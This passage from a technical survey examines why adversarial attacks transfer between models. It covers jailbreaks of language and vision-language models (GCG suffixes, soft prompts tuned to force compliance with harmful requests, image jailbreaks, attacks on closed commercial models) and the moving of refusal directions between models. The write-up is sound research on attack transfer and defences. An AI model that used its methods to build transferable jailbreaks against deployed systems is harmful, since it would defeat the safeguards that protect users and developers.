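The trade-off begins only when the budget is full. While some positions still have no effect, the optimizer can fill them with specific tokens without removing any general ones. Transfer should rise or hold steady early in tuning, then fall once the optimizer can improve on the source model only by replacing general tokens. A larger budget should delay the fall. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the allowed pixel change, many more of their images fooled the target, which fits this account, but bigger changes might also transfer better for other reasons.

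A developer will accept only so much damage to a model's ordinary abilities from safeguards. The more of that damage comes from training against one known attack, the less room is left for training against others.

### Regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart

These mechanisms correspond to different forms of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen when someone optimizes a measure instead of the goal it stands for.

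In Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional form, the measure is the sum we began with, the goal plus normal noise. Selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise, so the goal will predictably be lower than the measure. They say that no inexact measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nevertheless calls it the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. These views are compatible because the shrinkage formula is one such correction, and a researcher can use it to predict the size of the gap but not to close it.

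In the extremal form, optimization pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Sometimes the researcher has fitted too simple a relationship, such as a straight line through the nearly straight part of a curve. In other cases the relationship itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, which depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmosphere's boundary layer.

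A full budget creates a change of this second kind. Source scores and transfer may rise together until the budget is full, then move in opposite directions. A researcher who estimated k from lightly tuned attacks would then get both the direction and the amount wrong for heavily tuned ones. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to extrapolating beyond one's data and says it is harder to anticipate than the regressional form.

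The causal form arises when someone raises the measure without advancing the goal. A teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, for example, but the students learn nothing from it. When people write jailbreaks without targeting a particular model, one quality, such as persuasiveness, may cause both a high source score and good transfer. But white-box tuning with a gradient search can raise the source score without making the prompt more persuasive.

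This would explain why high source scores went with better transfer among Angell and colleagues' fixed prompts but worse transfer among Kurakin and colleagues' multi-step image attacks. However, the forms can occur together, and neither experiment was designed to separate them.

Manheim and Garrabrant's remaining form, the adversarial one, requires another agent with different goals, such as an attacker who studies a safeguard's test and looks for what it misses.

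### A proof about multi-step attacks

Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that multi-step attacks overfit. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, study the "interactions" between the parts of an adversarial change to an image. Two pixels interact if changing both raises the classifier's error by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. If each change alone raises the error by 1 and both together raise it by 3, the interaction is 1. The full definition averages this over all combinations of other pixels that could be changed at the same time.

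Wang and colleagues prove that multi-step attacks produce larger interactions than one-step attacks, and suggest that strong cooperation between pixels is a sign of overfitting. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, extend the argument. They approximate the error ℓ near an image x by

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta^{T}\nabla\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T}H\delta$$

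where δ is the change to the image and H a matrix that records how the slope for one pixel alters as another pixel changes. Under this approximation the interaction between pixels a and b is δ_a H_ab δ_b, and the sum over all entries of the matrix is δᵀHδ.

The next step is to split the gradient into components along the directions in which the error curves (the eigenvectors of H). Let λ be the curvature in one of these directions. A one-step attack of size β multiplies the gradient's component by β. An attack that covers the same total in infinitely many tiny steps multiplies it by

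$$\frac{e^{\beta\lambda}-1}{\lambda}$$

because it recomputes the slope after each step, and in a curved direction the slope has grown in the meantime. The effect resembles compound interest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, λ is never negative, so this multiplier is never smaller than β. When βλ = 1 it is 1.72β, and that direction contributes 2.95 times as much to the sum of interactions as it does in the one-step attack.

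Part of this increase comes from size, since the multi-step change is at least as large in every direction. The fairer comparison gives both changes the same overall length. The researchers say they "cannot fully prove" the result in this case, but the proof can be completed. For equal lengths, the square of the one-step multiplier must equal the average of the squared multi-step multipliers, weighted by the squared gradient components. The multi-step multipliers increase with λ, so the above-average ones belong to the more curved directions, which count for more in the sum of interactions. The multi-step total therefore cannot be smaller than the one-step total.

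With only two classes, however, the paper's assumptions leave a single curved direction, and the gradient lies along it. Two attacks of the same size then make exactly the same change, so the interactions are equal regardless of the number of steps.

A more serious problem is that δᵀHδ includes each pixel's interaction with itself. If H is diagonal, no two different pixels interact, yet the sum can still be larger for the multi-step attack. So the theorem doesn't quite establish that the multi-step attack produces larger interactions between different pixels, which is the property the researchers associate with overfitting.

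The proof also depends on simplifications that real attacks violate. It approximates the error using only first- and second-order terms and assumes that changing the image doesn't significantly alter which of the network's units are active. It also omits the standard attack's sign and clipping operations, on the grounds that almost all methods use them. Omitting them is reasonable when comparing two multi-step attacks, but less so when comparing a one-step attack with a multi-step one, because with the sign operation those attacks can change the image by different amounts, as in the 2016 experiment.

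Even if we accept the result about interactions, the link to transfer needs separate support. Zhang, Wang and colleagues rely partly on a finding by Xie and colleagues that multi-step attacks transfer less well than one-step attacks. But Zhang, Benz and colleagues dispute that claim, so the proof can't settle the disagreement. In terms of S = G + E, larger interactions might mean a larger E, but we can't infer from them whether G has fallen.

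The researchers also base an argument on the wrong labels to which a model assigns the highest probability. If the source model ranks "dog" second for a picture of a cat, an attack will tend to push the image towards "dog", which helps less against a target model that ranks "horse" second. They prove that one-step attacks have smaller interactions when the source model spreads its remaining probability more evenly over the wrong labels. The proof assumes that the model's internal directions for different labels are perpendicular and equally strong. They also assume, plausibly but without proof, that such attacks transfer better.

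Their experiments provide more direct evidence. Using 50 ImageNet photographs and four networks, they varied an attack's settings while holding the length of the change constant, and found a strong negative correlation between interactions and transfer. Adding a penalty for interactions to the attack's objective also improved transfer significantly. This improvement would be expected under the fixed-budget account if interactions roughly measure the source-specific part of the change, because discouraging them leaves more of the budget for changes that work on other models.

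## Why a change made inside one model rarely works in another

The attacks discussed so far change a model's input, and part of their effect usually carries over to other models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that a change to the activations themselves may hardly carry over at all, even if nobody has overtuned it. All language models accept text, so an attacker can give any two of them the same altered input. But activations have no common format, because each model develops its own coordinates during training. For example, the seventeenth number in one model's activations has no particular relation to the seventeenth number in another's.

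### Same function, different coordinates

Gupta and colleagues start with two networks that give the same output for every input. The first turns an input x into a vector of H activations, φ(x), and computes its output as a weighted sum of them. The weights w are its readout:

$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

The second network holds the same information, but an invertible matrix Q has mixed the activations, and its readout compensates for the mixing:

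$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{T}w, \qquad \tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

Since the networks agree on every input, they also agree on every altered input, and an input attack does exactly the same damage to both. Now add a vector δ to the activations instead. The first network's output changes by w·δ, and the second's by

$$\tilde w\cdot\delta = w\cdot(Q\delta)$$

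These are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, which means that both networks have the same readout.

For example, suppose network A has activations (3, 1) and outputs the first, while network B has the same activations in the opposite order, (1, 3), and outputs the second. Both output 3. Adding 2 to the first activation in each network raises A's output to 5 but leaves B's at 3.

To find out how large the mismatch typically is, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The most damaging change of a given length points along w, so the transfer ratio R is the cosine of the angle θ between w and Qw:

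$$R = \frac{w\cdot Qw}{\lVert w\rVert^2} = \cos\theta, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. With H = 4,096, a common width for models of seven or eight billion parameters, the typical size of R is about 0.012. An attack that moves the source's output by 100 would move the target's by about 1, and half the time in the wrong direction. The chance that R is above 0.1 or below −0.1 is less than three in a billion. The typical size of R is proportional to 1/√H. The paper describes the harm as falling exponentially with H, but only the chance of a large R falls that fast.

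The derivation also implies that choosing a better direction for δ raises the source score but, on average, does not change the effect on the target. Under a random rotation, every δ of the same length has the same distribution of effects on the target, however well it works on the source. The transfer ratio therefore shrinks as the attack improves, but only because its denominator, the source score, grows. In S = G + E, E makes up almost all of the score from the start, so stopping tuning early would not increase transfer.

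Input attacks can transfer between models, but the derivation doesn't show that they must, because it assumes that the two networks compute the same function, which real models never quite do. Nakkiran, for instance, deliberately designed an attack that changed only the input and did not transfer. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) derived conditions on the training data that guarantee transfer between simple models, and gave examples in which it does not occur.

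*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a study of image patches that mislead robot-control models, makes a weaker assumption, that the target's internal features are roughly a linear function of the source's. An altered image that shifts the source's features then shifts the target's too, because the target processes the same image. How much of the shift remains depends on the linear map's smallest singular value, which is the scaling factor for the direction the map shrinks most. If the map is a rotation, the shift keeps its full size in the target's own coordinates.

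### Classifiers, soft prompts and suffixes

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on ten image classifiers with the same design, ResNet18, trained from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They looked for a single change that would make one network, the source, misclassify 20 images from one class as another chosen class. They added the change either to the pixels or to the activations at one of four layers. The pixel attacks worked about as well on the other networks, or slightly worse. The activation attacks worked on the source but mostly failed on the other networks, although those at the first layer sometimes transferred a little. They suggest that the networks' activations have not yet diverged much at that layer.

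Raising the limit on the size of the change made the activation attacks stronger on their source model without improving transfer. Kurakin and colleagues saw the opposite with pixel attacks, where a higher limit helped mainly on the target model. A higher limit seems to help on other models only if the attack already has some effect there. The activation attacks' transfer ratio fell as their source score rose, as expected from the claim about white-box peaks, but nothing suggests that the extra strength made them worse on the other networks. Building the attack on as many as seven networks at once did not improve transfer either.

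For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are lists of vectors that replace the vectors for ordinary tokens in the model's input. They tuned 80 vectors on one model to make it comply with harmful requests, then inserted the same vectors into other models of equal width. The eight models formed three such groups, and each attack ran five times. Some soft prompts worked much better than others on their source model, but none, strong or weak, had much effect on any other model. If overtuning were the main cause, the weaker attacks should have transferred better. However, the researchers acknowledge that the unstable optimization limits what they can conclude about language models.

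Another possible explanation is that soft prompts fail to transfer because they have much more freedom than text attacks to fit the model they were trained on. In a model with a width of 4,096, a soft prompt has 327,680 adjustable numbers, while a typical GCG suffix has 20 tokens chosen from a fixed vocabulary.

The researchers also ran GCG on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They tuned each suffix on two models and tried it on 14 others, without any images. Success ranged from 0 to 100% and tended to be higher when the other models contained the same language model as the source. Text jailbreaks also transfer between ordinary language models, though unevenly.

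### Image jailbreaks on vision-language models

Gupta and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier negative result from *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024). Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues studied more than 40 open models. They used gradients to find images that make a model comply with many different harmful requests, then used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and helpful the replies were.

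The attack always worked on the model it was optimized against, usually within 500 steps, but it barely worked on other models. This was true whether or not the two models shared a language model or an image-processing component, and whether or not the language model had received safety training. Optimizing one image against eight models at once took about as many steps as optimizing against one. That image worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group, even after much longer optimization.

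This is puzzling if input attacks transfer, because an image is an input. Gupta and colleagues point to the design of most of these systems, in which a vision encoder turns the image into vectors and a small network called a projector converts them into the kind of vector the language model uses for tokens. An image therefore acts like a change to the language model's activations, made in coordinates that depend on the projector. When the researchers skipped the encoder and projector and tuned the converted vectors directly against the language model, the attacks did transfer.

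That last result also shows that some changes made inside one model can work in another. A change to the converted vectors is internal, and the paper's measurements show that different models represent the same image very differently at that point. The derivation allows for this because its condition concerns the readout. If the later layers of two models read the vectors in much the same way, a change to those vectors can work in both, however differently their projectors encode images.

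Schaeffer and colleagues found a few exceptions among closely related models. In one test, all the models started from the same weights and were trained on the same dataset, but the targets were also trained on additional data. The image raised the targets' harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the source. Using the 15% baseline for both source and targets, the transfer ratio is 0.34 to 0.62.

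An image also became less effective against the model it was developed on as that model was trained further. It scored 87.5% after the model's first pass through the training data, but only about 40% after the third, close to the 30% that the model scored without an attack. A developer who keeps training a model may disable some attacks on it by accident.

Attacking eight close relatives of a target at once brought the score on that target close to the maximum. The exception was a target whose projector was trained alone before being trained jointly with the language model. No image transferred to it, even though it started from the same weights as the source. Training the projector alone first in effect gives it a different starting point for the joint training, so this failure supports the idea that the projector blocks transfer.

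Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested another cause, which is that the attacker has so many inputs to choose from. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 allow about 10¹⁰⁴ suffixes. A 512-by-512-pixel colour image has 786,432 values with 256 settings each, which allows about 10 to the power of 1.9 million images. Among so many, the optimizer can easily find one that works on the source model, or on eight source models, but on no others.

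*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers evidence for this explanation. Its method restricts the patterns the image may contain and optimizes for the meaning of a reply instead of its exact wording. The paper reports strong transfer to other models and to requests not used in tuning, and it attributes earlier failures to overfitting to one source. Its images still reach the language model through an encoder, so image jailbreaks are evidently not inherently confined to one model. Both explanations may be partly right, because restricting the attack leaves fewer ways to exploit the peculiarities of one projector.

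### Carrying an edit across with a map

Someone who knows Q can make a representation edit transfer by inserting Q⁻¹δ into the second network instead of δ. By the same derivation, the effect is then w·δ, exactly as on the source. Nobody knows Q for real models, but researchers can estimate something like it by running both models on the same prompts and fitting a linear map that predicts one model's activations from the other's. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) used a related method to carry a steering matrix from GPT-2 Large to models of other sizes, fitting the map to word vectors rather than activations.

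The most extensive test is *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), which used 11 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers took the refusal direction from one model, mapped it into a target model, and added it to the target's activations while the target answered harmless requests. Their "recovery" is a transfer ratio that divides the resulting rise in refusals by the rise from adding the target's own refusal direction.

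| Prompts used to fit the map | Recovery |
|---|---|
| School maths problems only | 2% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% |
| Ordinary questions plus harmful and harmless instructions from other collections | 88% |
| Ordinary questions plus 512 instructions like those that defined the direction | 102% |

Random directions recovered at most 1%, so the effect comes from the direction itself. Sixteen harmful and 16 harmless instructions were enough to replace the 512. Model size hardly mattered either. With those instructions in the map, a direction from a one-billion-parameter Llama recovered 101% in a 70-billion-parameter one.

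Armstrong and colleagues explain the differences by coverage. A map can learn how two models correspond only in directions along which its training prompts vary, and maths problems hardly vary in harmfulness. The coverage score c measures, from 0 to 1, how well the prompts cover the direction being carried. If the two models are linearly related on those prompts, the angle θ between the mapped direction and the target's own satisfies, on average over noise,

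$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

where κ depends on the pair of models and is at least 1. Ordinary questions gave c = 0.88, which at best limits the angle to 28 degrees. Adding the instructions raised c to 0.995 and lowered that limit to under 6 degrees. For comparison, an unmapped direction under a random rotation would be about 90 degrees off.

Strength on the source seems to matter much less than coverage. Mistral 7B's own refusal direction made it refuse only 20% of harmless requests. The researchers excluded Mistral as a target because it refused just 9% of harmful requests to begin with, but kept it as a source. With 32 instructions added to the map, 97% of the 500 runs recovered at least 80%, so most of the 50 runs that started from Mistral must have succeeded. A direction that scores poorly on its source can evidently work well in other models, probably because it still captures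 the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

Other mapping experiments have had weaker results. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) carried directions for truthfulness and sentiment between three models, using maps fitted only on neutral text. Mapped steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own directions, while mapped probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's accuracy above chance. The probes did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. The probe ratios matter to developers who want to reuse a classifier that reads activations, but they are inflated because the target probes were close to perfect. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes kept 65% to 79% and still did better in nine of the 12 comparisons.

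In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) found a more serious problem. After Syed trained four small models on insecure code, they often inserted code into answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting a direction mapped from another model reduced the number of such answers by 13 to 46 out of 115 in six of the 12 pairings. But random directions, or directions at right angles to the mapped one, often did about as well. In the tests that used a model's own direction, by comparison, random directions did almost nothing in three of the four models. The mapped directions may have been so long that subtracting any vector of that length would have disrupted the behaviour. Making a model refuse harmless requests, as Armstrong and colleagues did, is a stricter test, because an arbitrary disturbance is unlikely to produce a refusal.

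Without controls such as random directions, an edit can appear to transfer when it has only disturbed the target model. For example, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that a direction for flattery translated from Llama to Qwen produced strikingly similar behaviour in both. Disturbance is a less likely explanation here because flattery is a specific behaviour, but the evidence would be stronger if the translated direction were compared with random ones.

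### Is a random rotation a fair model?

When two models are trained independently, copying an edit from one to the other without mapping it is much like applying a random rotation to it. Gupta and colleagues ran pairs of such models on the same 100 texts and compared their activations directly. The average cosine similarity was below 0.05. Identical directions would give 1, and a random rotation would give a value near 0.

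Internal changes transfer better between closely related models. One study fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama on three different datasets and saved versions along the way, giving 13 models including the original. The average cosine similarity between any two was above 0.9. Soft prompts tuned on one version consistently worked on others, often as well as on their source. Fine-tuning had left the coordinates almost unchanged, so Q, the matrix relating one model's coordinates to another's, was close to the identity. An internal attack tuned on an open model should therefore work on many of its fine-tuned copies, and a steering vector may too.

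Even between independently trained models, a rotation fitted on some words can carry over to others. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) gave each word a vector, the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted one rotation between two models using 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Steering a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, so they compared the side effects of each rotated vector with those of the target model's own vector. In late layers, the correlation between the two sets of side effects was 0.72, compared with 0.78 for the best unrestricted linear map and about zero for a rotation fitted after shuffling the word pairs.

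Murphy and Brostow also explain why rotations are the natural kind of map to consider. Most language models rescale their activations to a standard length before each layer processes them. Rotating all the activations preserves their lengths, so the next layer can compensate for the rotation, but it can't undo a stretch in one direction in the same way. This fixes the angles within each model, but it doesn't explain why two separately trained models should have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow can only conjecture that both models learn the same relations between concepts.

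In their experiments, rotation worked poorly between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text. Rotated vectors had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and the best linear map did little better. The derivation also has only one layer of activations, while real models have dozens. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) learned maps between 42 pairs of models and found that each target layer corresponds to a band of source layers. The maps were worse when each target layer had to match a single source layer.

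Transferring an edit therefore depends largely on access to the target model. Fitting a map requires the target's activations, which are unavailable for closed models, so an outside attacker cannot fit the rotation. An attacker or developer who does have those activations hardly needs the map for refusal. Armstrong and colleagues rebuilt the refusal direction inside the target from the same 32 instructions, and it recovered 97% of the full effect.

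## Image classifiers: do stronger attacks transfer less?

Altered images avoid the coordinate problem because an attacker can give the same picture to any classifier. Researchers have also measured transfer between image classifiers for longer than between any other models, so we can test the claim about white-box peaks quite directly. The simplest test is to run one attack for more and more steps and count how many of its images fool a second model.

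Targeted attacks, which try to make a model give one particular wrong label, are much harder to transfer than untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack such as the least-likely-class method transfers only if the second model makes the same mistake as the first.

### Early attacks that got worse with more steps

Some early results looked like clear overfitting. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) ran the basic iterative method on Inception v3 for 1 to 10 steps, then tested the resulting images on three other networks. Success on those networks gradually fell as the number of steps rose. The paper concludes that iterative attacks "easily overfit a white-box model". *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) reports a similar decline for several iterative attacks between 1 and 20 steps.

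But the decline may have another cause. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual recipe, in which the size of each step is the total allowance divided by the number of steps. If the two earlier papers followed it, their longer attacks probably made smaller changes to the image. Zhang, Benz and colleagues raised the same objection to the 2016 experiment.

The 2017 paper also introduced a remedy, an attack that adds a running total of past gradients, called momentum, to each new gradient so that successive steps point in similar directions. With momentum, success on the other networks stayed high through ten steps. Momentum may help by averaging out quirks that appear in one gradient but not the next, or because pixels that keep moving the same way end up nearer the limit. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it does show that the decline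 occurred with one version of the attack and not with iteration in general.

In the 2020 test, the plain attack, the momentum attack and the paper's own attack had identical success curves on the source model but succeeded at different rates on the second network, so white-box scores would not have shown the difference.

### Why targeted attacks needed hundreds of steps

Researchers have conventionally stopped untargeted attacks after about 10 steps, according to Suya and colleagues. According to a 2021 study described by Gu and colleagues, researchers also stopped targeted attacks after a few steps for no good reason, and so overestimated how hard these attacks are to transfer. In that study, even conventional attacks combined with simple transfer aids often produced the chosen label on other models when run for enough steps.

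The 2021 study, which Weng and colleagues attribute to Zhao and colleagues, also recommended a different loss, the quantity that the attack minimizes. A classifier gives each label a raw score, or logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the target label's probability. The recommended "logit loss" is the negative of the target label's logit.

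Weng and colleagues compared the two losses on 1,000 images with an allowance of 16. All the attacks used momentum and small random changes to the image at each step. The source network was ResNet-50, and the table gives the percentage of images that a different network gave the chosen label.

| Network attacked | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Logit | 31.4 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
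| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 27.0 | 40.2 | 42.7 |
| VGG-16 | Logit | 23.8 | 55.0 | 62.4 |
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.4 | 27.6 | 29.1 |
| Inception v3 | Logit | 3.1 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| Inception v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |

After 20 steps, the two losses differed little, and the logit loss had reached less than half of its eventual success on DenseNet-121. More steps helped both losses, but cross-entropy gained little after step 100.

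Cross-entropy levels off because it depends on probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Suppose there are only two labels, and let m be the margin by which the target label's logit exceeds the other one. Then the loss and its slope are

$$\ell = \log\left(1+e^{-m}\right), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target logit is −0.5 when the two labels are tied, about −0.007 at a margin of 5 and about −0.00005 at a margin of 10. By then the source model assigns almost all its probability to the wrong label, so raising the target logit further barely lowers the loss. Weng and colleagues found that the margin stopped growing at around that point. With the logit loss, the slope is always −1, so the attack keeps raising the target logit, and the margin, long after the source model's prediction has changed.

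A small gradient should not matter by itself, because these attacks use only its sign. It can matter when the attack uses momentum, because large early gradients may outweigh the tiny later ones unless the attack rescales them first. Cross-entropy also pushes hardest against the other labels that the source model currently ranks highest, and a different model may rank different labels highest.

If saturation is the problem, delaying it should improve transfer. Weng and colleagues divided all the logits by a constant before computing cross-entropy, so the margin has to grow by the same factor before the loss levels off. After 300 steps, dividing by 5 raised transfer to DenseNet-121 from 42.7% to 77.8%, higher than with the logit loss. Dividing by 0.5, which makes saturation happen sooner, reduced transfer to 19.5%. So a bigger margin on the source model went with better transfer, the opposite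 of what the claim predicts.

Transfer rates still differ greatly between network pairs. With VGG-16 as the source, cross-entropy attacks produced the chosen label on at most 0.6% of images, however long they ran, and logit-loss attacks on at most 13.9%. In a test on Google's commercial image-recognition service, logit-loss attacks tuned on four networks at once produced the chosen label for 16 of 100 images and some wrong label for 51.

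Transfer also depends on which label the attack targets. With cross-entropy loss, transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 was 77.4% when the attack targeted the label ranked second, but only 7.0% when it targeted the label ranked last of 1,000. With the logit loss, transfer for the last-ranked label fell only to 52.4%. The least-likely-class attack in the 2016 experiment targeted the last-ranked label, which probably explains part of its poor transfer.

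### What happens in longer runs

Most later studies found that transfer rises with more steps and then levels off. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) found that it levels off at around 20 to 30 steps for many attacks. In *Face-Off* (2020), a study of edits that hide a person's identity from face-recognition software, increasing the number of steps from 100 to 800 improved transfer.

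Transfer sometimes declines as an attack runs for more steps. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) tested targeted attacks made on ResNet-50 against Inception v3, running them for up to 400 steps. The success rate of one standard attack fell from 2.6% at 100 steps to 1.8% at 400. The paper's method first shifts the image at each step in the direction that hurts the attack most, so the optimizer has to find a change that also works on nearby images. With this method added, the same attack's success rate rose from 6.6% at 100 steps to 9.3% at 400. The decline looks like mild overfitting, and the added method worked much better than stopping early would have.

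The most recent test used six commercial models that accept images as well as text, including GPT-5.4. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports average success of 69.5% at 100 steps, 85.5% at 300, 82.5% at 400 and 84.5% at 500. The attack fooled every model less often at 400 steps than at 300. But each model was tested on only 100 image pairs, and if every model received the same altered images, a few that happened to turn out worse at 400 steps would lower all six scores. Between 300 and 500 steps, success rose on two models, fell on three and stayed the same on one, so it seems to level off rather than fall. The researchers chose 300 steps because it had scored best in this test, so 85.5% is probably slightly too high.

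Suya and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot know the best stopping point in advance. They advise researchers to run each attack until its success levels off, and to compare attacks by the amount of computation used instead of the number of steps. In these studies, running past the plateau reduced transfer success by a few points at most, while stopping well before it often reduced it by tens of points. This is contrary to the overfitting account, which implies that running until the plateau is risky.

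### Half-trained and slightly robust source models

Changing the source model can improve transfer as much as changing the attack. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) saved copies of five kinds of classifier while training them on CIFAR-10. The most transferable attacks came from copies saved well before the end of training. For ResNet18, the momentum attack reduced another ResNet18's accuracy to 2.23% when tuned on a half-trained copy, compared with 15.63% when tuned on the fully trained version. The plain iterative attack improved even more, reducing accuracy to 2.20% with the half-trained copy and 22.40% with the fully trained one.

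They chose the best copy after seeing the transfer results, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. However, for nearly all the attacks, the same copy was best against every target, so an attacker could choose it by testing on other models. The gains were generally smaller on ImageNet, and one design, MobileNetV2, gained almost nothing. They found no such gain between two adversarially trained networks.

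Slight adversarial training of the source model also helps attacks transfer. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trained source models to resist changes of various sizes. As that size grew, attacks tuned on the models transferred better to ordinary classifiers at first, then worse.

Their explanation combines two properties, gradient similarity and smoothness. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle θ between the source's gradient and the target's on the same image. If an attack makes a small change δ along the source's gradient, the target's error rises by approximately

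$$\lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{target}}\rVert\cos\theta$$

where g_target is the target's own gradient. With a cosine of 0.2, the attack does a fifth of the damage that an equally large change along the target's gradient would do.

Smoothness describes how slowly the source's gradient changes as the image changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues measure it by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix H from the proof about multi-step attacks, and a smaller value means a smoother model. On a smooth model, the gradient after twenty steps still points roughly where it did at the start, while on a less smooth one the attack can climb a small local peak in the error that other models do not have.

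Adversarial training improved smoothness quickly at first and then hardly at all, while gradient similarity kept falling, so a small amount worked best. The exact amount varied with the dataset and with how much the attacker was allowed to change the image.

Results from other training methods support this account. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that four common ways of altering the training data all reduced gradient similarity. The most extreme, CutMix, pastes part of one photograph into another. At full strength, it cut transfer to a ResNet50 from 79.9% to 19.5%. Small-budget adversarial training raised transfer to 87.8%. Sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that keep the error low even if the weights shift slightly, raised it to 97.5%. This method makes the source model smoother while keeping its gradients similar to those of other models.

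Miller and Vosoughi's results are also consistent with this. Their best half-trained copies were smoother than the finished models, and momentum helped more when the source was less smooth. In a regression, smoothness, gradient similarity and the source's design explained 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also adapt a theorem that gives a lower bound on transfer. The bound rises with smoothness, gradient similarity and the attack's success rate on the source model, though actual transfer need not rise with it. Still, nothing in the theory implies that white-box success reduces transfer, and none of these gains required a weaker attack. The quirks that limit transfer seem to come largely from the source model's lack of smoothness, so an attacker can avoid many of them by choosing a smoother source and then attacking it as hard as possible.

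### Does a more robust source transfer better?

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, which appeared in November 2025, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) found that a source's robustness score doesn't predict transfer among defended models, even if a little robustness helps. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers by accuracy under a strong white-box attack, took one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and tested how well nine attacks transferred from these ten sources to the other defended models. The correlation between the source's robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack.

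With only ten sources, a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance. A correlation can also miss a relationship that rises and then falls. The defended models came from a benchmark that tests them against changes of 8 on the 255-point pixel scale, so most of their developers presumably trained for changes of that size. The test therefore provides little evidence about lightly trained sources and doesn't contradict Zhang, Hu and colleagues.

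Transfer depended much more on whether the source and target were both defended or both undefended. Averaged over the nine attacks, undefended sources added 71 percentage points of error on undefended CIFAR-10 targets, while defended sources added at most 22. On defended targets, undefended sources added 2.5 points and defended sources added 7 to 9. With the best attack, using a defended source instead of an undefended one raised the added error on defended targets from 3.4 to 17.2 points. Benchmarks that use only undefended sources therefore make defended models look safer than they are.

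*RobustBlack* (2024) offers a likely reason. Defended models' gradients are more similar to one another than to those of ordinary models, even between very different designs. But using a defended model as the source helped only modestly in the paper's experiments, where attacks on the strongest defence succeeded at most 12.5% of the time.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (December 2025) reported much stronger transfer in *Defense That Attacks*. They adversarially trained 36 kinds of ImageNet classifier and compared some of them with ordinary versions. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked images, so lower numbers mean stronger transfer.

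| Source | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The adversarially trained targets classified only about two-thirds of unaltered images correctly. Attacks from ordinary source models lowered their accuracy by less than 20 percentage points, while attacks from adversarially trained source models lowered it by about 50.

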